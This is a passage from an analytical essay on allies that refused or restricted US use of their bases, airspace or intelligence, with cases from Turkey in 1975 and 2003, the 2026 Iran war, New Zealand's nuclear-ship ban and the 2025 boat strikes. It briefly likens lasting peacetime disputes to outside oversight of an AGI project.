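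Two years later, when Iraqi insurgents were killing Americans almost daily, an interviewer asked Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to name the greatest mistake of the war. He answered that if the 4th Infantry Division had come in through Turkey, it would have captured or killed more members of the old regime, and the insurgency would have been weaker, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Chief Reflects on Invasion Regrets*. In CBS News' *Rumsfeld Rues Turkish Obstruction*, he explained that American forces had to advance from the south, and by the time they took Baghdad, much of Saddam's army and intelligence service had scattered into the northern cities.

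Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the insurgency owed more to the chaos after Saddam's fall, for which the Pentagon had not planned. He added that the Pentagon could have delayed the invasion a week or two until the division arrived. Thomas Donnelly of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, thought a northern force would have made a "huge, huge difference" to stability there just after the war. But he expected the benefit to have been temporary, because nobody in Washington foresaw how widespread the resistance would be.

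Later military writing mostly supports the critics. The U.S. Army War College's history of the war found that the United States had deliberately kept the invasion force small and that it could not fill the void when the Iraqi state collapsed. Military Review (2006), an American army journal, argued that people had exaggerated how much more troops would have helped in 2003, citing the division's planned attack through Turkey as an example. Even Lieutenant Colonel John Agoglia, the American war planner who had helped negotiate in Turkey, claimed much less than Rumsfeld. In an interview quoted by The Washington Times (2006), he said that the United States had not needed the Turks to carry out the operation, though their support might have produced better conditions in the north afterwards.

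Rumsfeld's argument also leaves out that, under the bargain, Turkish troops would have followed the American division into northern Iraq, where Kurdish officials were predicting clashes with them. A northern front might have caught more of Saddam's officers but also started a second conflict.

The refusal probably let some members of the regime escape, but it does little to explain the insurgency, which had much larger causes. Rumsfeld also had an obvious interest in blaming another country's parliament. He later said he had not meant to criticise Turkey, according to Aviation Week's *Rumsfeld Disavows Criticism of Turkey*.

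### Kuwait and the other hosts

Like Turkey, other neighbours of Iraq set limits. On 31 March 2003, during the fighting, Knights described what each host was allowing.

| Host | Terms during the invasion |
|---|---|
| Kuwait | Ground forces, combat aircraft and overflight, without restriction |
| Oman | Combat aircraft and overflight, without restriction |
| Qatar | Full use of the Al Udeid air base |
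| United Arab Emirates | Reconnaissance aircraft only |
| Saudi Arabia | A command centre, tankers, surveillance and rescue aircraft, and aircraft that suppress air defences; no strike aircraft and no major ground force |
| Jordan | No major ground force |
| Turkey | Limited overflight; no ground invasion |

Saudi Arabia's restrictions may have hampered the United States as much as Turkey's refusal did. In 1991 the Americans and their partners could attack across the whole 488-kilometre Saudi border with Iraq. In 2003 their main land forces had to go through Kuwait, whose container port had 21 deep-water berths, compared with 39 at the Saudi port of Dammam. An advance from Saudi Arabia could also have avoided the cities along the Euphrates, where Iraqi resistance was strong. Most strike aircraft had to fly from carriers or distant bases, so they made fewer sorties and needed more tankers.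 Kuwait took in as many combat aircraft as it could hold, which made its airspace dangerously crowded. American forces partly solved the problem by flying from captured Iraqi airfields.

Knights concluded that restrictions on bases could make an American operation longer, harder, deadlier and more expensive, but could not stop it. He made an exception for Kuwait, without which the United States could not have mounted a credible ground invasion.

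His judgement has held up well, but Kuwait was important partly because Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Turkey had all turned the ground forces away. Kuwait was then the only way in, and its government could have stopped the ground war by refusing too. But it was the host least likely to refuse, because it most wanted Saddam gone. Iraq had invaded and annexed Kuwait in 1990, so Kuwait was perhaps the only Arab state that could justify such help to its own people.

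### A refusal the government could not trade away

In 2003 the American president had won over the Turkish government, but that was not enough, because Turkey's constitution requires parliament's permission before foreign troops can enter, except where a treaty such as NATO's obliges Turkey to admit them. Gül and Erdoğan did not control parliament's decision, and the deputies had voted in secret, which made it hard to pressure them individually. In 1973, by contrast, President Nixon had only to change the Portuguese prime minister's mind, and he did so with a single threatening letter.

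A parliamentary vote is also awkward to punish. The Bush administration was furious in private, but in public it described the result as an expression of Turkish democracy. It could hardly condemn the vote while promising to bring democracy to Iraq. A prime minister who had refused on his own authority would probably have faced harsher treatment.

These advantages depend on the other side knowing about the obstacle in advance. If Washington had believed in December that the Turkish parliament might refuse, it could have asked for fewer troops or planned around Turkey from the start. Instead it assumed that a party with two-thirds of the seats would pass the motion, which was reasonable because parliament had approved every earlier motion of this kind. The next Turkish government to warn that its deputies might refuse would be easier to believe.

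A legislature can also change its mind. The same deputies approved overflight less than three weeks later, and in October they agreed to send Turkish troops to help stabilise Iraq. A parliamentary refusal lasts only until enough deputies change their votes, and a government that wants to say yes can keep trying to persuade them.

Mello (2018), in *Parliaments in security policy*, argues that the old scholarly view of parliaments as unimportant in decisions about war has become less convincing since the end of the Cold War. In August 2013 the British House of Commons refused to support military action against Syria over its use of chemical weapons. President Obama then decided to ask Congress to approve an American strike. The National Interest's *Cameron's Syria Failure Parallels 2003 Turkey Iraq Vote* argues that he would not have felt obliged to do so without the British vote. Congress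 never voted on the strike, and Washington instead accepted a deal with Russia to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

If that reading is right, the British vote had more influence on an American decision than the Turkish one did, although the United States could have struck Syria without British help. The vote apparently worked by making it harder for Obama to act without asking Congress. How much it contributed is hard to judge, because Obama had doubts of his own and many members of Congress were opposed.

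### A refusal without a demand

Turkey's government had a clear list of what it wanted from Washington in return for approving the troop transit. The deputies who voted no had not agreed on any terms, and some of their motives were incompatible, so no single concession could have satisfied them all. Nationalists in the AKP feared that the United States would help the Iraqi Kurds found a state. The party's Kurdish deputies were reportedly worried that Turkish troops would attack the Iraqi Kurds. Others objected to a war on a Muslim country or did not trust American promises, as Mark Parris, a former American ambassador to Turkey, wrote for the Washington Institute.

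President Sezer's condition, a new United Nations resolution, came closest to a common demand. But the United States was already trying and failing to get such a resolution. Some observers thought the Turkish vote had made this harder by encouraging undecided members of the Security Council to resist American pressure as well.

In the last days before the war, Gül, by then foreign minister, reportedly tried to revive parts of the old agreement. Washington was no longer interested and asked only for the use of Turkish airspace. By May, Turkey had no noticeable presence at the meetings on Iraq's future. When parliament offered troops in October, the American administrator in Baghdad, Paul Bremer, objected, and the United States dropped the idea.

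Deputies who only wanted to keep Turkey out of the war mostly succeeded. No American army invaded Iraq from Turkish soil, and Turkey did not join the fighting. But a refusal can only win concessions if the refusing state says what would end it. Turkey had done that in 1975, when it closed American facilities to press Congress to lift an arms embargo.

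## The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Arab states that host them. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which oil tankers leave the Persian Gulf. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and in June the American and Iranian governments signed a memorandum to end the war. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, and the war was still going on in early December.

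Washington needed host countries in western Europe, the Mediterranean and the Gulf, and several of them refused part of what it wanted. Most of these refusals only made American operations slower or more awkward. A refusal by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait in May apparently stopped an operation, though perhaps only for a few days.

### Spain closes its bases and airspace

American aircraft passed through the Spanish bases at Rota and Morón in the weeks before the war, as the United States moved forces towards the Middle East, according to The Aviationist, an aviation news site. Spain stopped this once the bombing began. In early March a large group of American tanker aircraft left the two bases. Rasheed and Al Hasan (2026), in *America's Gulf Bases Are No Longer Shields*, count 15 American planes that left southern Spain.

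Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told the lower house of parliament that his government had refused to let the United States use the bases for "this illegal war". It had also rejected every flight plan connected with operations in Iran, including those of refuelling aircraft. On 30 March the defence minister, Margarita Robles, said that the ban also covered Spanish airspace. In The Aviationist's interpretation, she was confirming an existing policy, so Spain may have closed its airspace before her statement.

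Spain made exceptions for aircraft in an emergency and for flights unrelated to the war, though it could not easily tell which flights were unrelated. American C-17 transports, for example, fly to and from the Middle East every day even in peacetime.

The refusal denied the United States a good bomber base. Before the ban, the country had reportedly considered stationing bombers at Morón, which hosted B-52s during the 1991 Gulf War. From there they could have flown down the middle of the Mediterranean and avoided most national airspace. Instead the Air Force put its B-52s and B-1s at Fairford in England, which added many hours to each flight. Some flew out over the Atlantic and past Portugal, much as the F-111s had in 1986.

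Fairford was still a workable substitute. It has hosted American bombers many times and has an ammunition depot nearby at Welford. Portugal also kept Lajes open, as it had in 1973. Tankers, electronic-warfare jets and radar aircraft crossed the Atlantic by way of the Azores.

B-2 stealth bombers flew from Missouri and did not need a European base. They entered the Mediterranean through the Strait of Gibraltar, where international law protects passage by air as well as by sea. Spain had banned the bombers from its own airspace, but it also manages a large area of international airspace and cannot turn aircraft away from it. Spanish air traffic controllers therefore spoke to the bombers on the way and helped keep them clear of airliners.

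Kwon (2026), in *When Refusal Doesn't Matter*, argues that the war disproved the belief that an ally could stop an American war already under way by refusing bases. The Spanish case supports this. Spain refused only after it had let the build-up through. An earlier refusal might have caused the United States more trouble, because Britain also refused its bases at first, but Lajes was open and American bombers were flying from Fairford by mid-March.

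### Italy, France and Britain

Italy's refusal was much narrower. In March it blocked American bombers bound for the Middle East from landing at Sigonella, an air base in Sicily. The United States had reportedly failed to ask permission, according to Cook's *'European Hunger Games'* (Newsweek, 2026). The Italian government said the request had come too late, according to *How Allies Learned To Say No to Trump* (New Lines Magazine, 2026). Either way, Italy objected to the procedure and did not close Sigonella to the Americans in general, so it could still agree to later requests.

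What France refused is less clear. Some reports said that it had closed its airspace to American aircraft, as Spain had. But on 13 March a flight-tracking service followed a B-1 south from Fairford across France, and The Aviationist lists the route over France as one of the two that the bombers mainly used. If France imposed a ban, it must have covered only certain flights or begun later. Access to French airspace also reduced the effect of Spain's decision. In 1986 the two countries had together forced American bombers to fly around them over the sea, but in 2026 at least some bombers could take the shorter route over France.

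Britain at first refused to let the United States use British bases, then allowed it for a narrow set of defensive operations. Later in March it extended this permission to attacks on Iranian missile sites and other weapons that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Britain could still call these attacks defensive because they protected shipping, but in practice "defensive" operations now included bombing Iran.

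British consent brought some danger. In November the United States moved its aircraft out of a second British base because of Iranian threats, after withdrawing from Fairford over similar concerns, according to Arab News' *US aircraft evacuated from second UK base due to Iran threat* (2026). The loss of Morón would have mattered more if this had happened in March, though a threat that reaches the west of England would presumably reach southern Spain too.

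### The Gulf states under attack

All the Gulf governments refused to let American forces launch attacks on Iran from their facilities but allowed other uses, such as refuelling, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. Responsible Statecraft's *Iran war shows perils of America's Mideast bases*, however, calls American bases in the region a key launchpad for the attacks. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because a bomber may be unable to reach its target in Iran without refuelling on the way.

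Iran did not accept the distinction and declared that any country whose territory the Americans used against it was a legitimate target. In less than two weeks it fired thousands of missiles and drones at American bases in the region, killing seven American soldiers and wounding at least 140. At Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, an Iranian strike destroyed an E-3, one of the Air Force's few large radar aircraft, and damaged several tankers.

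Iranian missiles and drones hit airports, hotels, energy plants and data centres as well as the bases. Middle East Eye's *Gulf states derailed Trump's 'Project Freedom' by cutting US access to airspace* reported that Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas had stopped completely, and that analysts expected hotel occupancy in Dubai to fall from 80 per cent before the war to 10 per cent in the second quarter of the year. The attacks were still going on in the autumn. Arab News' *Kuwait, Bahrain fend off Iranian aerial attacks* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two countries had defended themselves against another round.

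Analysts disagree about whether the bases brought these attacks on the Gulf states. Responsible Statecraft regards the bases as easy targets and wants the United States to start closing them. The Middle East Institute replies that Iran would very probably have attacked any Gulf state that cooperated with Washington, with or without a base. Nobody can test this, because every Gulf state cooperated to some extent. The Gulf states had barred American strike missions from their runways, but Iran still attacked them, so this partial refusal gave them little protection.

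The Gulf states could not stay out of the war by refusing the use of their bases, because they were already under fire. They also depended on American interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones. They now needed to know that the United States would protect them if it provoked Iran again.

### Project Freedom

By the start of May the ceasefire had lasted more than three weeks, but the Strait of Hormuz was still closed and the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports. Saudi officials had been urging the Trump administration to drop the blockade and return to negotiations. On 3 May President Trump instead announced Project Freedom on social media. The navy would start guiding neutral countries' stranded ships out through the strait the next morning.

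The Hormuz operation needed many aircraft. Ships would have to move along narrow channels cleared of mines, with air cover against Iranian missiles and drones, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Hormuz Operation Could Resume This Week*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said destroyers and hundreds of fighters, helicopters, drones and reconnaissance aircraft were protecting the ships around the clock.

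On Monday two merchant ships got through the strait, although Trump had promised hundreds. Missiles and drones struck the United Arab Emirates and damaged Fujairah, its main oil port outside the strait. Iran denied responsibility but warned that it would take "destructive action" if anyone moved against it from Gulf territory. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the Iranian attacks "low-level harassment".

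Saudi Arabia refused to let the United States use Prince Sultan Air Base or Saudi airspace for Project Freedom. Kuwait also suspended access to its bases and airspace. On Tuesday 5 May Trump spoke to the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, who did not change his position, according to Jewish Insider's *Saudi Arabia denied U.S. use of airbases for Project Freedom*. That evening Trump announced a pause in the operation, which had lasted about a day and a half. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) called the Saudi decision an effective veto. It dates the operation from 3 to 6 May, apparently because it counts from when the operation was announced.

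The Saudis had several reasons. The announcement had surprised them, as it had Qatar and Oman, although the White House insisted it had notified its regional allies in advance. They thought the operation would antagonise Iran, and Caine's remark worried them because it suggested that the United States might not respond firmly if Iran attacked the Gulf states again. They also had less to gain than some of their neighbours from reopening the strait, since a pipeline to the Red Sea was still carrying about five million barrels of their oil a day.

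### Why Trump paused the operation

Trump gave a different explanation in the post quoted by Mediaite's *Trump Reportedly Backed Off Hormuz Plan After Angry Response From Allies*. He wrote that he was acting on "the request of Pakistan and other Countries". Pakistan was mediating between Washington and Tehran. He said the pause would last "a short period of time" to see whether the two sides could conclude an agreement.

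The next day NBC News, citing American officials, reported that Trump's real reason for halting the operation was to regain access to Saudi bases and airspace, according to The Daily Beast's *Stunning Reason for Trump War Plan Reversal Exposed*. A source close to the Saudi government told the news agency AFP that the story was untrue and that the Americans still had regular access, according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi source denies report on Trump U-turn over Hormuz operation*.

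The Saudi denial is hard to believe. A day later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing both American and Saudi officials, that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had lifted their restrictions, which implies that the restrictions had existed. In July American officials again told the newspaper that the clash with Riyadh had forced them to abort the operation.

Trump's explanation could also be partly true. The "other Countries" may have included Saudi Arabia, which supported Pakistan's mediation. But a deal was not as close as he implied, because the two governments did not sign their memorandum until 17 June. He may also have paused the operation because it was already going badly, a reason neither side mentioned. Shipowners and insurers did not find American protection credible enough for ships to return to the strait.

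Still, the United States had already started the operation when it lost access, and its own officials said it stopped because of the refusal. They spoke anonymously, and some may have wanted to blame the Saudis for a failing plan. Even so, the evidence is better than for any of the refusals of 1973, 1986 or 2003.

### How access returned

The Saudis withheld access for at most four days. The Wall Street Journal reported on 7 May that access had returned after further calls between Trump and the crown prince, and the Malaysian news agency Bernama carried the story the next morning in *Saudi Arabia, Kuwait Lift Restrictions On Us Military Access To Bases, Airspace* (2026).

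Trump at first appeared to have simply paused the operation in exchange for getting the bases back. The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 1 July that the White House had threatened to withhold interceptors Saudi Arabia needed against Iranian missiles and drones, and that Riyadh had backed down. The two accounts may both be right, since Trump could have given the Saudis their pause and still used a threat to help get the bases back. But if the threat had worked at once, he would not have needed to pause the operation, so it probably came late in the dispute or took some time to work.

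How long the operation stopped is also uncertain. On 7 May three American destroyers went through the strait and exchanged fire with Iranian forces, and defence officials said that escorts could resume that week. In mid-June Hegseth claimed that Project Freedom had never stopped, and that 125 million barrels of oil had passed through the strait. He had a motive to deny that an ally had halted an American mission. But if the United States kept helping ships through more quietly, "veto" is too strong a word for what the Saudis achieved.

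### Why Spain could not do the same

The most obvious difference is that a bomber only has to reach its target and return, even if the route is longer, while an aircraft protecting ships has to stay near them until another replaces it. Suppose a crew can fly for eight hours. From a base one hour away, it can spend six hours over the strait, but from a base three hours away, only two. Keeping the same cover then takes three times as many flights, and more tankers to refuel them. The extra distance from Fairford was an inconvenience for bombing Iran, but it would have severely hampered an escort mission.

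The United States had also put many of the tankers it needed at Prince Sultan Air Base. Saudi Arabia covers most of the land between the Red Sea and the Gulf, so aircraft coming from the west could not easily go around it. Kuwait's decision closed another base area at the head of the Gulf. In Europe, when one government refused, a neighbour had usually been willing to help, but Saudi Arabia and Kuwait share a border and refused at the same time.

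The United States still had some alternatives. It had aircraft carriers, and the reports do not mention Qatar, Bahrain or the Emirates withdrawing their permission. It could perhaps have continued with fewer aircraft and more risk. Trump decided not to, probably in part because he did not want the operation very much. Project Freedom was two days old, its results were poor, and the talks with Iran gave him a respectable reason to stop. Epic Fury was the war itself, and Washington would have gone to far greater lengths to keep bombing Iran than to continue an escort mission, even if Spain had been much harder to replace.

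The Saudis also made a request that Trump could grant. The crown prince asked him by telephone to reconsider one operation. Spain called the whole war illegal, and only ending the war would have satisfied it. In that respect Spain resembled the Turkish deputies of 2003, whom no offer from Washington could have won over.

Yet Spain was still turning American flights away in the fifth week of the war, while Saudi Arabia gave in within days. Prince Sultan Air Base was valuable to the Americans because it was close to Iran, but that closeness also meant Saudi Arabia could not do without American interceptors. Spain is too far away to be of much use in the strait, but it did not need help against Iranian drones. An ally's location can make its refusal powerful and also leave it badly exposed to American pressure.

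### Advice that Trump took

After the fighting resumed in July, Saudi Arabia influenced American decisions again, this time without any reported threat to withhold access. Iran had hit an American base in Jordan, and Trump was considering massive strikes on Iranian energy targets. Iran had threatened to respond to such strikes by hitting energy plants across the Gulf. On 1 August the crown prince called Trump to express concern, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and one source said he urged Trump not to go ahead with the strikes.

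The following day Trump told reporters that, at the urging of Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, he had scrapped a plan for "the biggest attack since World War II", Fortune (2026) reported. In November, Turkey and Saudi Arabia likewise urged him not to resume strikes, while Israel lobbied for them and the United States was moving a third carrier into the region. Trump told advisers that he might hold off unless Iran provoked him again, according to Arab News' *Trump tells advisers he may hold off on Iran attacks* (2026).

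If Trump meant what he said, the Gulf states prevented a far larger operation in August than they had stopped in May. Metz hoped refusals might bring this kind of restraint, but it seems to have come from persuasion. The crisis in May may have made Trump listen more carefully to the Saudis later. Or he may have listened because Saudi Arabia was helping the United States, having joined it in striking pro-Iranian militias in Iraq that same week. He may also have had his own doubts, since an Iranian attack on Gulf energy plants would have raised fuel prices three months before the midterm elections.

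None of this gave the Saudis a lasting say. Arab officials told the Wall Street Journal that Riyadh worried its relationship with Washington was not producing tangible influence. Asked about the dispute, a White House spokeswoman said Trump took the views of regional partners seriously but "he makes all decisions". The crown prince could usually get a hearing but had no recognised right to one, and in May Trump had launched Project Freedom against his advice.

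### Threats and penalties

The Trump administration was openly furious with the allies that had refused it. Trump called Spain "terrible" and threatened to cut off trade with it, but by early December there was no sign that he had done so. A trade penalty aimed at Spain alone would be awkward because the European Union conducts trade policy for all its members.

In June Hegseth announced a review of American forces in Europe, where about 80,000 troops were stationed. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon has ‘kicked off’ review of US force posture in Europe* that it was under way by late July. Officially, the review was about Europe taking more responsibility for its own defence, which American governments of both parties had demanded for years. But it came so soon after the quarrels over bases that many allies saw a connection.

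The cuts that Washington had actually announced by December did not match the refusals very well.

| Ally | Its conduct | Threatened or considered | Announced or done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Closed its bases and airspace to war flights | An end to trade; possible removal of destroyers from Rota | No cut at Rota, where a sixth destroyer arrived in October |
| Italy | Turned bombers away from Sigonella | Public criticism | No troop cut |
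| Saudi Arabia | Suspended access for a few days in May | Withholding interceptors; a smaller American presence | Access restored after the threat |
| Germany | Its chancellor said Iran was humiliating the United States | A larger withdrawal | About 5,000 troops to leave; several hundred more did not arrive as planned |
| Poland | Offered to host more American troops | Nothing reported | About 4,000 troops did not arrive as planned |

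Germany lost American troops because of a remark, and Poland, one of Europe's most eager hosts, lost the deployment of a whole brigade. New Lines Magazine argues that allies who disagreed in private and gave procedural reasons for refusing escaped unharmed, whereas Chancellor Friedrich Merz had embarrassed Trump in public. This explanation fits Italy fairly well but not Spain, where the prime minister denounced the war in parliament and every American sailor stayed at Rota.

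A better explanation for Spain is that the United States would have hurt itself. *USS John Basilone arrives in Cadiz* (Landeta, 2026) reported that the destroyer reached Rota on 15 October. It was the sixth American destroyer based there and completed a deployment that the two governments had agreed before the war. The ships form part of NATO's missile defences, according to *Rota (Cádiz) da la bienvenida al sexto destructor de la US Navy* (Europa Press, 2026). Within three weeks of the ship's arrival, two American commentators urged the Pentagon not to use the review to move the destroyers, in *On American destroyers, avoid a self-inflicted wound in Spain* (Montgomery and Bowman, 2026). They accepted that Spain had behaved badly but called removing the ships a gift to America's adversaries.

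The refusal of wartime access did not affect peacetime access, at least until December. Spain banned flights from Rota to the war in March but welcomed another American warship there in October. Both governments evidently wanted the base for other purposes. By December, Sánchez's government was also leaving office, which gave Washington another reason to wait before damaging a base it might soon find easier to use.

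### The review of forces in Europe

In September the Pentagon was considering much deeper cuts. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) relays an NBC report of options that would have removed up to half of the American troops in Europe. A 2025 law barred the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops unless it first consulted allies and studied the risks. But the law applied to money for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September, so it was unclear whether the limit still held after that date.

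By mid-November, people familiar with the discussions expected a smaller overall cut of about 5,000 troops, mostly in Germany, according to *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times. They attributed the change to higher European defence spending and the Pentagon's realisation of how heavily it relied on its forces in Europe to fight in the Middle East. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would also make large cuts harder to carry out.

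The war had therefore reminded Washington of its dependence on European hosts, including some that had restricted it. Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, said in October that the Americans were looking at the matter "nakedly through the lens of US interest", and that they were in Europe because it benefited them. This dependence gives allies some protection against reprisal, but it does not amount to influence over how the United States uses its bases. Nobody involved in the review is reported to have proposed giving them such influence.

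Saudi Arabia's position may be less secure. By July American officials were considering whether to move some forces out of the kingdom to countries that had helped more during the war. Kenneth McKenzie, a former American commander in the Middle East, went further in remarks cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. He called the present pattern of bases a historical "artifact" and recommended looking west, to Israel, which is further from Iran and which he expected to impose the fewest restrictions on American forces. His proposal has the same aim as the Air Force's efforts after the refusals of 1973, when it learned to do without foreign runways where it could. But Israel is also much further from the Strait of Hormuz, so its bases could replace Saudi ones more easily for bombing Iran than for escorting ships.

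The review was unfinished at the beginning of December. The Pentagon had planned to give Hegseth its recommendations on 1 December, but several European officials told Cook that the review was running late. Trump would make the final decision, and he was still complaining that Europe had not helped him against Iran.

In August the Pentagon sent European governments a questionnaire that asked, among other things, what conditions they would set on access, basing and overflight, according to an American military official who had seen it. Most of the questions concerned military spending, arms industries and what each country could contribute to joint operations. An Eastern European official said that previous administrations had not sent such a questionnaire.

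All of them replied, and several were already competing for the troops that others might lose. Poland and Romania presented themselves as the best places for American soldiers, and the Baltic states Estonia and Lithuania competed with each other. Vytautas Leškevičius, a former Lithuanian envoy to NATO, had warned in May against this "deeply unhealthy habit". A joint refusal would be hard to organise, because each of these governments wants American soldiers nearby in case Russia attacks, and has good reason to tell the Pentagon that it would set few conditions.

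## Refusals in peacetime: listening posts, port visits and shared intelligence

Most of the refusals described so far concerned a single war or mission. Allies have also refused to cooperate in peacetime, either to change an ongoing US policy or to stay out of it. These disputes are more like oversight of an AGI project than a quarrel over a bombing raid is, because they concern lasting policies and often involve information that Washington would rather keep to itself.

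Turkey used its control of American listening posts as leverage over the United States in 1975, and New Zealand did the same with its ports in 1985. In 2025, several governments withheld intelligence.

### Turkey closes the listening posts

Turkey invaded northern Cyprus in July 1974 with weapons supplied by the United States. Congress responded with a complete arms embargo, which took effect on 5 February 1975 against the wishes of President Gerald Ford. Over 90 per cent of Turkey's military equipment was American, so by the summer its air force was stripping some aircraft for parts to keep others flying.

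American intelligence agencies correctly predicted the response in a forecast written that February, the Office of the Historian's *Turkey After the US Arms Cutoff*. They expected Turkey to retaliate in stages and thought it might close sites that were extremely valuable to the United States but did little to defend Turkey, such as certain intelligence facilities. They thought Turkey would do this knowing it would not solve its problem.

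In June the Turkish government declared its defence agreement with Washington void and warned that it would later place American facilities in a "provisional status". On 24 July the House of Representatives nevertheless voted, by 223 to 206, against easing the embargo. According to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *NSSM 227*, a secret policy review written that August, Turkey took control of all the American installations within a day and suspended operations at the most sensitive ones. It did not interfere with the main work of Incirlik, the largest American air base in the country, which it regarded as a NATO installation.

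Censors have removed most of the review's passages on intelligence, but Time magazine described the losses that summer. Seven main sites and 18 supporting stations had monitored Soviet missile launches, nuclear tests and military radio traffic. Satellites could duplicate much of this work, but they could not stay above one launch site for hours to record telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. About 7,000 American technicians stayed to look after the equipment, so Turkey could easily reverse the closure.

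Ford met the Turkish prime minister, Süleyman Demirel, in Helsinki a week after the vote. Kissinger told reporters that Ford had offered $50 million in military aid if Turkey restored American rights at the bases. Demirel refused and asked for the full right to buy arms, according to a newspaper report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Turkey* file on the embargo. Turkish officials denied that Ford had named a sum.

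### How much the closure achieved

Congress partly lifted the embargo in October 1975, about ten weeks after Turkey closed the sites, but did not end it completely until 1978. Turkey then reopened some of the bases for a provisional year, according to a May 1979 newspaper report, *Turkey stalls on vital U.S. bases* (Papers Past). The two governments initialled a longer agreement in January 1980 (*US and Turkey initial accord on use of bases*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1980) and signed it in March. The United States lost important monitoring for about three years, and the two governments took almost five to settle the terms for using the bases.

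Sources differ on how much credit the closure deserves. *Middle Power Agency* (Cebeci 2026), a short essay on Turkish diplomacy, treats it as part of a deliberate campaign that won each of these concessions. A Congressional Research Service timeline (2024) instead lists intense lobbying by successive administrations before the repeal. These explanations are compatible, because the loss of intelligence gave the administrations a better argument. But Kissinger called the embargo a "calamity" in February 1975, five months before the closure, so the administration would have fought the embargo anyway.

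The partial lifting of the embargo that October is the best evidence that the closure influenced Congress. Turkey's threat in June to close the bases had not changed the House's vote in July, and Congress relented only after Turkey carried out the threat. But full repeal took another three years, which suggests the effect was not large, since Congress would presumably have acted sooner if the loss of telemetry had been intolerable.

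Cebeci calls the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, both in 1979, the decisive catalysts for Turkey's recovery. They came too late to explain the repeal, but they help explain why the 1980 agreement was so favourable to Turkey. The revolution cost the United States its listening posts in Iran, which had partly substituted for the Turkish ones. This made the Turkish sites more valuable, according to *Turkey Demands More U.S. Aid for Use of Bases*, a press clipping from the CIA's archive. Congress also needed to know whether the United States could monitor Soviet compliance with SALT II, a new treaty limiting nuclear missiles. Turkey's leverage was therefore greatest about four years after it first refused, because of events it had not planned.

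The refusal was easier to sustain because Turkey gave up sites that it did not need for its own defence and asked for one thing, which Congress could grant. Washington had also already cut off the arms, so it had little left to threaten Turkey with, whereas an ally that still receives American weapons has more to lose.

The dispute also had an older, less dramatic side that was closer to oversight. According to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library document, Turkey had been trying since 1966 to learn more about American operations on its soil and gain more control over them. Its first draft of a new defence agreement would have given it substantial control over all of them. After two years of hard negotiation it compromised on most points, and the 1969 agreement came with secret minutes that preserved much of the Americans' freedom of action. Years of bargaining had not given Turkey control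 over the work inside American listening posts, although it could shut one in a day.

### New Zealand and the nuclear ships

In July 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government under David Lange, which had promised to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of the country. New Zealand was a member of ANZUS, a defence treaty with Australia and the United States. A dispute began when the United States refused to say whether a ship carried nuclear weapons. The US Navy's policy was to neither confirm nor deny this for any particular ship, partly to avoid telling an enemy which ships to attack first.

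Early in 1985 Washington asked to send the *Buchanan*, an oil-fired destroyer that could carry nuclear anti-submarine weapons, to New Zealand. Lange's government could not establish whether it had any on board, and refused the visit. Japan and Denmark also banned nuclear weapons from their territory, but they had avoided this clash by not asking whether American warships carried any. They let the ships in and assumed that Washington was respecting the ban.

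The United States cancelled military exercises with New Zealand and sharply reduced the intelligence it supplied. In August 1986 it suspended its ANZUS commitment to defend the country, but it did not impose trade penalties. These reprisals were severe for a dispute over port visits to a small and distant country, because Washington also worried that allies such as Australia or Japan might try to choose which American ships to admit while staying under American protection.

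New Zealand did not give in, and in 1987 its parliament made the ban law. Under the act, a prime minister may approve a warship's visit only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons. The prime minister can decide this from New Zealand's own information and advice, so the United States, which refused to say whether its ships carried such weapons, does not have to declare anything.

The two countries kept cooperating more than their public quarrel suggested. The United States went on supplying its Antarctic stations through Christchurch. New Zealand remained in Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and opened a new satellite listening station at Waihopai in 1989. Lange, who had kept American destroyers out of New Zealand's harbours, later wrote that as prime minister he had not known how closely the country's listening posts were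 tied into the American network.

The navy never dropped its policy of neither confirming nor denying that its ships carried nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush ordered short-range nuclear weapons off American surface ships in 1991, but he did so because the Cold War was ending. Their removal made the ban easier to accept, and in 2016 an American destroyer, the *Sampson*, visited New Zealand with the prime minister's approval. New Zealand had won lasting control over its own ports but lost its American security guarantee. The ban, like Spain's veto over nuclear weapons, applied only in the country's own territory.

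### Intelligence on the drug boats

In September 2025 the American military began killing people on boats that it suspected of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. The Trump administration called these people enemy combatants in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Several friendly governments thought the strikes were illegal, and some had been helping the United States find such boats for years.

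Britain had supplied intelligence from its Caribbean territories to a task force in Florida so that the US Coast Guard could stop the boats and arrest the crews. On 11 November, Bertrand (2025) reported for CNN in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on the boats more than a month earlier. Her sources said that British officials feared the Americans would use it to choose targets, and did not want to be complicit.

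Canada continued to work with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence for lethal strikes. Canada cannot easily check how American officers use a report once they have it, so this condition has the same weakness as Spain's rules on the purpose of flights from Rota.

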